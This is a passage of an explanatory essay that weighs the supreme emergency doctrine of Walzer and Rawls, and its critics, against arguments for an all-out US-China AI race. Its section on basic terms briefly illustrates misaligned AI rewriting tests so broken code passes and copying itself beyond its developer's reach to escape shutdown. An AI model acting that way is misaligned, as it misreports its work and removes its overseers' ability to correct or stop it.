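# Supreme emergency reasoning in arguments for an all-out AI race

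## What is the AI race, and which ordinary limits would an emergency override?

Supreme emergency is a doctrine in the ethics of war which holds that a state may break the moral and legal limits that normally bind it if a threat to its survival is grave and close enough. The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the doctrine its best-known form, taking the phrase from Winston Churchill. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with the bombing of cities. Similar reasoning now appears in debates about artificial intelligence, where some American officials and company leaders say the United States must win a race with China.

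Suppose a government believes that a rival state may soon build AI far more capable than any human. The argument from supreme emergency concerns whether that government may drop the safety tests on its own most powerful systems, hide the work from legislators and the public, or break legal duties it would otherwise keep, in order to build such AI first. Few advocates of racing use the phrase "supreme emergency", so the argument is largely a reconstruction that combines premises they do assert with a philosophical doctrine that most of them never cite.

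An all-out AI race is a state's effort to reach the most advanced AI first, giving speed priority over safety, openness and ordinary law. A government can spend heavily on its AI industry without racing if it would still accept delay for the sake of safety. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar definition, in which a state races when its AI policy is driven mainly by the aim of getting there before others. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the case for racing assumes that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who gains that control, and that some rival is already racing or is likely to.

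### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. A superintelligent system might, for example, design a new class of missile in an afternoon, using reasoning that no human engineer could follow. Some researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better successors, which then build even better ones.

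Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. If a programmer asks a misaligned system to fix software so that it passes its tests, the system might rewrite the tests so that the broken software passes, instead of fixing the fault as an aligned system would.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its developer cannot reach, where shutdown orders would have no effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that a misaligned system might do this because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, including goals nobody meant it to have. They also describe a slower route, in which people hand over one decision after another to systems that each behave as intended, until human wishes no longer determine the overall outcome.

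A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state might gain one if its AI could find every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher at once, since the enemy could then no longer deter an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The state would have this advantage only while it controlled the AI.

### Where the contest stands in late 2026

Most estimates made during 2026 put American companies between three and eight months ahead of Chinese companies on publicly available models. Many of these estimates concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run the models on their own machines. Chinese companies release many of their strongest models this way.

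The most recent estimate of the lag between open-weight and proprietary models is also among the smallest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days had passed since then. A lag measured this way grows until the next release and then drops.

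Government testers have found longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. According to NDTV, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the same model and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The two bodies reached different results for the same model, so part of the spread in estimates must come from how they measured.

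The gap also depends on the skill. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, the model beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it trailed the top US models in a joint test of hacking skills that UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a week later. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks built around flaws in browser software, it never ran its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the strongest US models did so on an average of 20. The hacking test probably matters more to a government worried about military power, although it predates K3.1 Pro.

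These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the actual American lead could be longer or shorter than the lead measured from public models.

It may also be about to grow. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Chinese company Z.AI had already fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation,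 the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast the technology improves. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. At that pace, a lag of 93 days is a little less than one doubling. This estimate is rough because the lag and the horizon come from different tests.

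METR's time horizon trend has held up better than the individual horizon estimates. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026) raised a sharper objection about work outside the tests in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Fast progress on well-specified tasks is therefore hard to dispute, but progress on messy real research looks much slower.

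AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for this speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers.

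It is much less clear whether China is racing in the strict sense than how far behind its models are. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the two countries as locked in a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. But Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that policymakers in Beijing are not aiming for AGI. He said they want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government, and that the armed forces want it too. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Two countries can compete hard in AI even if only one of them, or neither, is running the race that the emergency argument describes.

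### Limits in war, and how firmly they hold

The doctrine of supreme emergency comes from just war theory, which concerns how a war can be morally justified. One part of the theory, *jus ad bellum*, covers when a state may go to war. Its conditions include a just cause such as defence against invasion, a decision by a legitimate authority, and the failure of peaceful means. The other part, *jus in bello*, covers how a state may fight. Traditional theorists judge the two separately, so in their view a country defending itself against an unprovoked invasion still does wrong if it shoots its prisoners.

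Non-combatant immunity, the rule that no one may deliberately attack civilians in war, is part of *jus in bello*, the rules for how wars are fought. It does not forbid every act that kills civilians. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, expecting some deaths in nearby houses, may be within the rule if those deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain, but bombing the houses to terrify the people living there would break it. Supreme emergency is a claim that a state may sometimes order that kind of deliberate attack on civilians.

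Whether that claim can be right depends on how strict the rule is. Suppose a commander could save other people by destroying a town of 1,000 civilians. If the prohibition is absolute, the commander may not do it, even to ensure a nation's survival. If the rule gives way to an ordinary weighing of costs, the commander may do it to save 1,001 people. Many people hold a middle view, in which saving 1,001 people, or even 5,000, would come nowhere near justifying the attack, but preventing the massacre of an entire people might. Supreme emergency reasoning needs this middle view, because an absolute prohibition allows no exceptions and an ordinary weighing of costs could permit the attack without an emergency.

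Overriding a limit means breaking it while it still applies. A private driver with a bleeding passenger and no legal exemption overrides the rule by running a red light, whereas an ambulance driver who does so with the siren on is usually exempt under traffic law. Even if the private driver was right to run the light, they may owe an apology or compensation to a cyclist hurt on the way.

### Three kinds of limit on an AI program

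The limits that would hinder a government in an AI race differ in who can lawfully remove them. They would seldom include the prohibition on bombing a town.

People have moral rights that no law can remove, such as the right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death, without consent, for someone else's advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that losing control of superintelligence could endanger human survival, which would put even a Bolivian farmer at risk, though Bolivia's government takes no part in the race. A state that knowingly imposed such a risk would have to show that the farmer's right does not cover this case or that something overrides it.

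Legal obligations arise from statutes, contracts and treaties. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would damage American prospects against China. A legislature persuaded by this can change its copyright law, and developers who then rely on the change break no legal duty. A government would invoke an emergency to act against a law that is still in force, or against a treaty that it cannot rewrite alone.

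Administrative safety rules are instructions that an agency issues under powers it already has. For example, an agency might require government testers to examine a model's hacking skills before its developer may release it. The Trump administration faced a roughly similar decision in June 2026. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), safety and national security concerns had the administration still debating how best to release two Anthropic models when a new Chinese model drew praise for matching the abilities of another Anthropic system. An agency can usually withdraw its own rule after weighing the costs and benefits, without having to claim that the nation's survival is at stake.

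One decision can involve all three kinds of limit. Suppose an official waives the hacking test for a model that criminals could use to shut down hospitals. The waiver may be lawful if only the agency's own rule required the test, but it breaks the law if a statute required it. In either case, the patients have a moral claim not to be put in grave danger for the sake of a faster release, and the agency's power to waive its own rules does not let it waive that claim.

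## What did Churchill and Walzer mean by supreme emergency?

When Winston Churchill wrote of a "supreme emergency" in December 1939, he wanted to override a legal limit, the neutrality of Norway. Britain had been at war with Germany for three months, and Churchill was First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy. German industry depended on iron ore from northern Sweden. In winter, when ice closed the Baltic ports, trains took the ore to Narvik on the Norwegian coast. Ships then carried it south inside Norway's territorial waters, where the British navy could not lawfully stop them. Churchill proposed to mine those waters to force the ships out to sea.

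In his memorandum to the Cabinet, dated 16 December, Churchill conceded that this would infringe international law. But he argued that Britain was fighting to restore the rule of law and to protect small countries, which would all lose their independence if Germany won. In his view, Britain therefore had a right, and even a duty, to set aside temporarily some of the laws it was defending. He wrote that "the letter of the law must not in supreme emergency obstruct" the people responsible for enforcing it.

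The rest of the memorandum does not suggest that Britain was desperate. Churchill called the plan a major offensive operation that might decide the war, and he thought Britain had more to gain than to lose if Germany responded by attacking Norway or Sweden. The Cabinet discussed the paper on 22 December and declined to act. Ministers approved the mining only in the spring. The navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and German forces invaded Norway the next day, after months of preparation.

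Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, finds two arguments in the memorandum. The first, which he calls the sliding scale, is that the more just a country's cause, the more rules it may break. Walzer rejects this because the law of neutrality exists mainly to protect the citizens of neutral countries, and a Norwegian sailor loses no rights because Britain's cause is good. The second, the argument from emergency, is that the Norwegians keep all their rights but Britain may override them because the alternative is so terrible.

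For Walzer, a government that pleads necessity is making two claims. The strategic claim is that it cannot avoid defeat without the forbidden act, and the moral claim is that it must avoid defeat. He tests both on Germany's invasion of neutral Belgium in August 1914. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that the invasion broke international law, that "necessity knows no law", and that Germany would later make amends. Walzer thinks this argument has the right structure, since the chancellor did not pretend that Belgium had done anything to deserve attack. But both claims were false, because Germany had other ways to defend its territory and stood to lose only Alsace-Lorraine and some colonies.

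Churchill's moral claim was much stronger than his strategic one, since Walzer agrees that the Allies had to defeat Nazism. The strategic claim was weak because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle in the west, and the government had full confidence in its navy and hoped for a quick victory. By Walzer's standards, then, the situation Churchill called a supreme emergency was not one.

### The bombing of German cities

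The emergency came a few months later. By the end of June 1940 Germany had occupied Norway and defeated France, and Britain had no army in Europe. Britain could strike Germany itself only with the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command.

That June, official orders still required crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after German bombers attacked Coventry, Bomber Command's instructions were simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 crews had orders to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories, with the stated purpose of destroying civilian morale. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, recommended that year that the bombers concentrate on working-class housing, and calculated that they could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

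British bombers could operate effectively only at night, and their crews often had little idea where they were. In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on Cherwell's staff, finished a study of about 650 photographs taken on 100 raids that June and July. Among aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target, the Butt Report found these shares within five miles of it:

| Conditions | Share within five miles |
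|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the bombers never attacked their target, so only about one in five of those sent out came within five miles. Five miles was a generous standard, because a circle with that radius covers nearly eighty square miles. The head of the air force, Charles Portal, objected that the weather had been bad and that Butt had covered only a tenth of the missions. But studies after the war supported Butt, finding that 49 per cent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country. New radio aids improved accuracy only slowly. Canada's official air force history describes a raid in April 1942 in which 69 aircraft bombed Cologne using only the radio aid Gee, and some of their bombs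 fell as far as ten miles away.

These figures undermined the usual defence of bombing near civilians, which is that the factory is the target and the deaths around it are a side effect. Walzer points out that British commanders could no longer honestly say this, because they could foresee that the bombs would destroy the surrounding streets and probably miss the factory. If they wanted to keep bombing Germany on a large scale, they would have to attack cities.

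Walzer estimates that the policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. He holds that it set the precedent for the American attacks on Japanese cities, and estimates that Allied terror bombing in both theatres killed more than half a million civilians.

### The two tests of the danger

Walzer is suspicious of the language of emergency, which he says leaders use to prepare people for brutality. Every war is a crisis for those who fight it, so he requires a danger to be both grave and imminent. The impending loss of a border province is not grave enough, and a murderous regime too weak to attack anyone for a generation is a grave danger but not an imminent one.

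Walzer uses the test of gravity to answer an argument that politicians often make. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin wrote that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that we often expect individuals to risk death rather than kill an innocent person, and that for a state the answer depends on what defeat would bring. Defeat can mean a small loss of territory, an embarrassed government or heavy reparations, but it can also mean the exile or murder of millions. A country facing any of these may have run out of ordinary means of resistance, but only a threat of the last kind could justify attacking civilians.

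Walzer thought Nazism met this test because its victory would have been "immeasurably awful" even for the people who survived it. He does not argue for this at length, but relies on the historical record of Nazi rule and assumes that his readers share his judgement. The example therefore illustrates an extreme case without settling how bad a lesser threat must be to meet the test.

The Nazis threatened all of Europe, but Walzer also asks whether a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would be enough for a supreme emergency. He answers yes, "though not without hesitation and worry". He hesitates partly because he does not allow a private person to kill a bystander to save their own life. He rejects the idea that a nation may do more because it contains more people, since large nations would then have greater rights than small ones. He suggests instead that people can live in a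 world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable. He admits that he may not have fully explained the difference.

Under the test of last resort, even a grave and close danger does not permit attacks on civilians while other means of fighting and winning remain. This test was harder to meet in 1940 than Churchill suggested when he said that the bombers alone could provide the means of victory. Walzer replies that nobody had a right to be so certain. Britain could have waited for a better moment to attack, or used its bombers to support its armies, as some officers wanted.

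Walzer therefore treats the decision as a wager, in which the government is sure to commit a crime, the killing of innocent people, to prevent an immeasurable evil that may or may not come about. He declines to estimate the odds, and says only that the bombing was easier to justify the more certain a German victory seemed without it. Leaders who take the wager may find they killed for nothing. They can defend themselves only if they studied the case as closely as they could, took the best advice, looked for alternatives, and did not let panic or self-interest shape their view of the danger.

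Churchill presented the bombing to the public partly as repayment for German raids on Britain. Reprisal and revenge were both popular defences of the bombing, but Walzer gives them no weight, and he considers revenge the worse argument of the two. Support for reprisal raids was weaker where people had been bombed themselves. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in some barely touched rural areas of northern England wanted such raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London.

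### When the justification ran out

Walzer dates the emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. His best evidence for the end date comes from Churchill, who wrote in July 1942 that bombing had been Britain's answer to how it would win when it was fighting alone, but that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had since opened other possibilities. By Walzer's argument, the attacks on cities should have stopped then, but Churchill wanted the bombing to continue on an increasing scale.

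Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after this point. The raids on cities continued until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had virtually won. Walzer puts the death toll from the February 1945 attack on Dresden at about 100,000, roughly four times the number historians now accept. After Dresden, Churchill drafted a note to his chiefs of staff questioning the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror", but he withheld it.

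Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from 1942, argued that the raids would shorten the war and so save lives overall. For Walzer this is a different argument from supreme emergency, and it fails even if Harris was right about the numbers. In Walzer's view, Britain could override the rights of civilians to avert the danger of losing to Nazi Germany, but not to win sooner or with fewer losses, because almost any war offers chances to save some lives by taking others.

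Walzer tests that distinction against the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. President Harry Truman's military advisers thought that an invasion of Japan might bring a million more American casualties, and Japanese losses would have been much higher. American bombers were also burning Japanese cities with conventional bombs, and had killed an estimated 100,000 people in a single raid on Tokyo in March. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, believed that no responsible person could have refused to use the bomb if a few explosions could end the war.

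Walzer accepts that millions of deaths would be a great evil and that extreme measures might be warranted to avert it, but he objects that in 1945 the threat came from the United States itself. In 1940 the British could argue that unless they bombed cities, the Nazis would conquer and slaughter, whereas in 1945 the Americans argued that unless they dropped the atomic bomb, they would do something worse themselves. They were committed to an invasion and more fire-bombing only because they demanded unconditional surrender. Walzer argues that Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion", so it was enough to defeat them without overthrowing them, and the Americans owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation.

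That description of Japan's war is disputable, since millions of Chinese people died in the Japanese invasion. Still, Japan had lost the war by the summer of 1945 and could not have conquered the United States or its allies.

The bomb project also continued after the original reason for it was gone. The scientists who pressed President Roosevelt to begin the project, many of them refugees from Europe, were afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 the Allies discovered that German scientists had made little progress. Walzer writes that this ended the scientists' own supreme emergency.

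### Why the act stays wrong

Walzer holds that even if the bombing of 1940 to 1942 was justified, the leaders who ordered it did wrong, because the people in the bombed cities had done nothing to lose their right to life and the emergency did not cancel that right. He describes the leaders as accepting "the burdens of criminality", and says we must judge both that they were right to order the bombing and that it was wrong.

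Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. It arises when someone in public office can meet a grave responsibility only by doing a serious wrong, and is guilty of that wrong even though refusing would have been worse. Walzer argues that a leader may choose to die for a moral principle but may not decide that everyone else should die for it. Leaders hold office to protect the community, so in the extreme case they must put its survival first. They show their honour by accepting responsibility afterwards.

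Britain did this badly. Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong, but Harris, unlike other well-known commanders, received no peerage after the war. When Walzer wrote, Westminster Abbey had a plaque naming the fighter pilots who died but none for the bomber crews, whose losses were far heavier. Walzer concedes that Harris and the crews had reason to complain, since they had done what their leaders asked. He thinks Churchill should have told the country openly what had been sacrificed for its survival, and praised the crews' courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they did. Since Churchill did not do this, Walzer sees the refusal to honour Harris as a small step towards restoring the rule Britain had broken.

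The guilt also gives people a reason to ask whether the emergency is over. They have less reason to ask if they think the emergency makes the killing innocent. Walzer warns that a public that looks away from necessary crimes will lose the ability to say where necessity ends.

Walzer returned to the subject in "Emergency Ethics", a lecture he gave at the US Air Force Academy in 1988 and later reprinted in the collection *Arguing about War*. According to Calder's review of the collection (2005), the lecture puts more weight on the survival of the community. Walzer distinguishes threats to a community's territory, government, prestige or honour from threats to its "ongoingness", his term for its continued existence as a people with a shared life that it can hand on. Only the destruction of humanity would be a greater loss, in his view. A country can therefore lose a war, and even its system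 of government, without facing a supreme emergency.

The lecture also states the limits more tightly. The threat must be far more immoral than the response, it must be close to succeeding, and the response must be the only way to hold it off. But Calder complains that Walzer never says what counts as a community, so almost any threatened group could claim the exemption.

### Rawls's exemption

The political philosopher John Rawls adopted the doctrine from Walzer. In the magazine essay *50 Years After Hiroshima* (Rawls, 1995), he calls it the "extreme crisis exemption". In *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1999), he uses Walzer's name for it and says that his account of just war does not differ significantly from Walzer's. But his version adds some restrictions.

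Most importantly, Rawls makes the exemption available only on behalf of "well-ordered" societies, so an outlaw state could not invoke it even if it faced destruction. Well-ordered societies include liberal democracies and what he calls decent peoples. A decent people need not be democratic, but it is not aggressive, respects human rights, and consults its members through representative bodies. Outlaw states refuse to comply with reasonable rules between peoples, for example by going to war to advance their own interests.

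What Rawls calls a "benevolent absolutism" falls between these groups. It respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in political decisions. It has the right to defend itself in war, but it apparently lacks the exemption because it is not well-ordered. Walzer sets no such condition, since his concern is the fate of the people under threat. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers, among other questions, whether a country's enemies could also invoke the doctrine.

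Rawls argues that the Allies could not let Germany win because Nazism was an incalculable evil for civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy in Europe was at stake. An ordinary enemy would not create a supreme emergency. A democratic people might do better to accept defeat, he writes in the 1995 essay, if offered moderate terms that did not humiliate them and left room for a decent political relationship. Hitler offered no such prospect, since he meant to rule his enemies by terror and force.

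Rawls also requires that the forbidden act do some "substantial good", not just bring a doubtful marginal gain. He does not discuss the difficulty this creates for the British case. When Britain was most in danger, about half its bombs landed in open country. The inaccuracy that made cities the only practical targets also made it doubtful that attacking them would stop Germany. Until Butt reported in August 1941, the government could at least say that it did not know how badly the bombing was going.

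Rawls's dates are looser than Walzer's. He holds that the exemption lasted from the fall of France until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in the second half of 1941, and he allows that one could extend it to the end of the battle of Stalingrad in February 1943. In his view, the bombing of Dresden came far too late to qualify, and the United States never had the exemption against Japan. Even while the exemption lasts, other prohibitions stay in force, such as the one against torturing prisoners of war.

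### The conditions of the doctrine

Between them, Walzer and Rawls set the following conditions for overriding a limit as basic as non-combatant immunity:

1. The danger must be grave. It must threaten a whole political community with something like massacre or enslavement, and must be a far greater wrong than the act meant to prevent it.
2. The danger must be imminent, so close to succeeding that the state cannot wait for a better moment.
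3. The danger must come from someone else. A state may not count a disaster that it would itself cause and could avoid by changing its aims.
4. The act must be a last resort, with no less harmful measure that has a reasonable chance of averting the danger.
5. The act must be likely to do substantial good. This condition is explicit only in Rawls.
6. Leaders must have studied the evidence, taken the best advice available and guarded against panic and self-interest.
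7. The permission ends when the danger recedes or another way of meeting it opens up.
8. Leaders must admit that the act was wrong, accept responsibility for it and work to restore the limit they broke.
9. For Rawls, though not for Walzer, only a liberal or decent society may invoke the exemption.

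## What is wrong with the doctrine, and how do its defenders reply?

Some critics of supreme emergency argue that Britain did not face one in 1940, or that Walzer describes the danger too loosely. Even if they are right, a government in a different emergency could still appeal to a tighter version of the doctrine. Other critics deny that any danger, however grave, could make it right to kill innocent people deliberately, an objection that would rule out the tighter version too.

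### Did Britain have to bomb cities?

The bombing of German cities may not have been a last resort. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that ministers had to choose between bombing cities and doing nothing only because the air force had spent two decades preparing to bomb cities. In 1918 its chief of staff, Frederick Sykes, wanted raids on crowded industrial centres to break workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, who dominated the air force between the wars, said the army's policy was to defeat the enemy's army, but "ours is to defeat the enemy nation".

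Another officer, John Slessor, disagreed. In lectures to the Army Staff College between 1931 and 1934, he recommended attacking supply lines, communications and headquarters, and supporting troops directly. American airmen attacked German supply lines with great effect just before the Normandy landings in 1944. Bellamy thinks that if Slessor had prevailed over Trenchard, the government would have had many more options in late 1940.

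Bellamy also considers attacks on cities bad strategy. They use up bombs that a state close to defeat needs against the enemy's army. Destroying factories may weaken an enemy in the long run, but it could not have stopped an invasion fleet already gathering in the Channel ports. In Bellamy's view, Britain survived because the German air force failed to win control of British skies. Despite the bombing, German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944.

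This evidence that the bombing failed is stronger than the evidence that an alternative would have worked. Slessor was planning for a war in which British troops were fighting on the Continent, and after the fall of France there were none there. Crews who could not find a city at night would have struggled to find a railway junction. Still, a government that spends twenty years building only one kind of weapon has a weak claim that circumstances forced it to use it.

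Even if Bellamy is right about all the history, it doesn't refute the principle, because Walzer already permits attacks on civilians only when no other means are available. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (2011), Primoratz considers the bombing an unjustifiable atrocity, yet defends a stricter version of the doctrine. Bellamy makes the broader claim that better alternatives always exist, and finds it hard to recall a war that anyone won by killing civilians. That record should make leaders doubt any plan to attack civilians, but it cannot prove that such an attack will never be necessary.

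The Australian philosopher Tony Coady raises a different historical objection, about what British leaders knew. According to Lowy's *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*, Coady holds that nothing less than genocide could even begin to justify harming civilians. Coady argues that in 1940 the cabinet knew that Hitler persecuted Jews and political opponents, but did not yet know of any plan for extermination. Walzer's description of the Nazi threat therefore relies on knowledge that came later.

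Lowy replies that the signs were already clear. German laws had deprived Jews of citizenship by the mid-1930s, and the international press reported the organised attacks on synagogues, shops and homes in November 1938. She concedes that this evidence does not fully explain why the cabinet chose to bomb cities, but it does show that British leaders had good reason to fear something much worse than an ordinary defeat.

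### Is the danger too loosely defined?

According to Lowy, Coady also calls the idea "too elastic" because it makes permission to kill civilians depend on people's subjective views of an emergency. Primoratz discusses a similar criticism by the philosopher Stephen Nathanson, who finds two different standards in Walzer's book. Walzer writes of a threat to "everything decent in our lives" when he describes Nazism, but elsewhere of the enslavement or extermination of a nation.

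Many people could sincerely believe that they face a threat to everything decent. Nathanson's examples include people who have lived for years under a brutal government, Americans after the attacks of September 2001, and the supporters of Osama bin Laden, who probably saw Western culture as such a threat. Requiring a threat of enslavement or extermination would be a clearer test, but Nathanson argues that Britain would not have met it and that people facing other huge disasters would reject it as too demanding. He concludes that non-combatant immunity should be absolute.

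Primoratz accepts the complaint about vagueness but not the conclusion. If Britain fails the clearer test, he argues, then Walzer chose a bad example, and the test may still be sound. He goes through Walzer's descriptions of the danger and discards most of them. He cannot make sense of a threat to "morality itself", since both prisoners and guards kept making moral judgements even in Nazi and Soviet camps. A threat to a community's "survival and freedom" might mean only that a state would lose its independence, which is not bad enough to justify mass killing. Enslavement can mean anything from ancient slavery to Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, and an enslaved people can still hope for freedom.

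Primoratz holds that only the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land could justify a deliberate attack on civilians. He calls these two cases "moral disasters". He includes expulsion because a people without a homeland may lose its shared life almost as completely as one that is exterminated.

Primoratz demands more evidence than Walzer does that the attack will work. He objects that Walzer's wager accounts for the enormity of the threat but not the enormity of killing innocent people. In his view, leaders may deliberately kill civilians only if they have very strong reasons to believe both that the attack will succeed and that nothing else will. Without those reasons they must hold back, even if their own people face destruction. He therefore calls deliberately killing civilians "almost absolutely wrong".

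Critics may still fear that any exception will grow. Primoratz asks whether we could tell a people facing extermination to accept its fate because saving itself might encourage others to break the rule without good reason. This is a good reply when the danger is real, but leaders can be mistaken or lie. Bellamy points out that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have said that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would bring massacre and expulsion. He does not find the claim plausible, but massacre and expulsion are the dangers Primoratz lists. A precise definition makes false claims easier to expose, but it does not prevent leaders from making them.

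### Why should only states have the exemption?

Coady's second complaint is that Walzer favours states. Walzer originally held that terrorism by non-state groups is never justified, because they have other ways to pursue their cause in a democracy and terrorism is bound to fail under a totalitarian government. Yet the one campaign against civilians that Walzer defends was directed at a totalitarian state. Bertram (2005), in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, agrees with Coady that Walzer also applies a double standard to uncertainty, making allowances for governments that cannot be sure their methods will work but not for rebels in the same position.

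Coady argues that Walzer must either extend the exemption to others or abandon it. If rebels may use it, then perhaps a desperate individual or a huge corporation that supports many people's livelihoods may too. Each new claimant makes the exemption less rare, and its rarity is a large part of its appeal. Coady and Bertram would abolish it for everyone. Christopher Toner thinks that if states were permitted to kill innocent people, individuals would be too. He regards this as a serious problem for the doctrine but not a complete refutation.

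Several defenders extend the doctrine. Walzer later accepted that a non-state group facing genocide might be justified in resorting to terrorism, though he said that no recent terrorist campaign had been a response to such a threat. Schwenkenbecher (2009) also argues, in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, that the exemption can cover terrorism against innocent people. Primoratz gives the exemption to peoples, with or without a state, but not to companies or individuals. He argues that murdering a whole people is far greater in scale than murdering one person, and also destroys a community that frames every part of its members' lives. These replies revise Walzer's account of who may invoke the doctrine but keep its principle.

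### Whose way of life is at stake?

In *Walzer on Community and Emergency*, Sorell (2013) thinks Walzer values communities too highly. Walzer lets a government do serious wrong to protect its people's way of life, even if that way of life is not liberal. The regime may give religion or nationality more weight than a secular liberal state would, as long as it avoids murder, slavery and significant coercion. Sorell rejects this as too relativist and too sympathetic to highly illiberal ways of life.

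The word "community" can also obscure disagreement about what is worth saving. Suppose a country reserves its highest offices for members of one religion. A citizen from a minority may desperately want to prevent a massacre of the population but not want to preserve that arrangement. If the government says it is defending the community's way of life, it may be asking that citizen to share the guilt for a crime that protects other people's privileges.

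In *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, Sandin (2009) doubts that the end of a community is always a moral catastrophe, since communities come and go and ways of life change for many reasons. He imagines a small community that can survive only by doing something that kills an enormous number of people, some of them its own members and the rest scattered among other communities. No other community would disappear, but far more people would die than if the small one perished. Walzer's doctrine seems to permit the act, because he treats the loss of a community as worse than anything except the destruction of humanity.

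Defenders can accept much of this criticism. Rawls allows only liberal and decent societies to use the exemption, which excludes some of the regimes that trouble Sorell. Primoratz considers whether a people will be killed or driven out, and does not count the loss of a political system as a comparable disaster. Under that standard, a minority people could invoke the exemption if its own government set out to exterminate it.

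### Can a right give way and still be a right?

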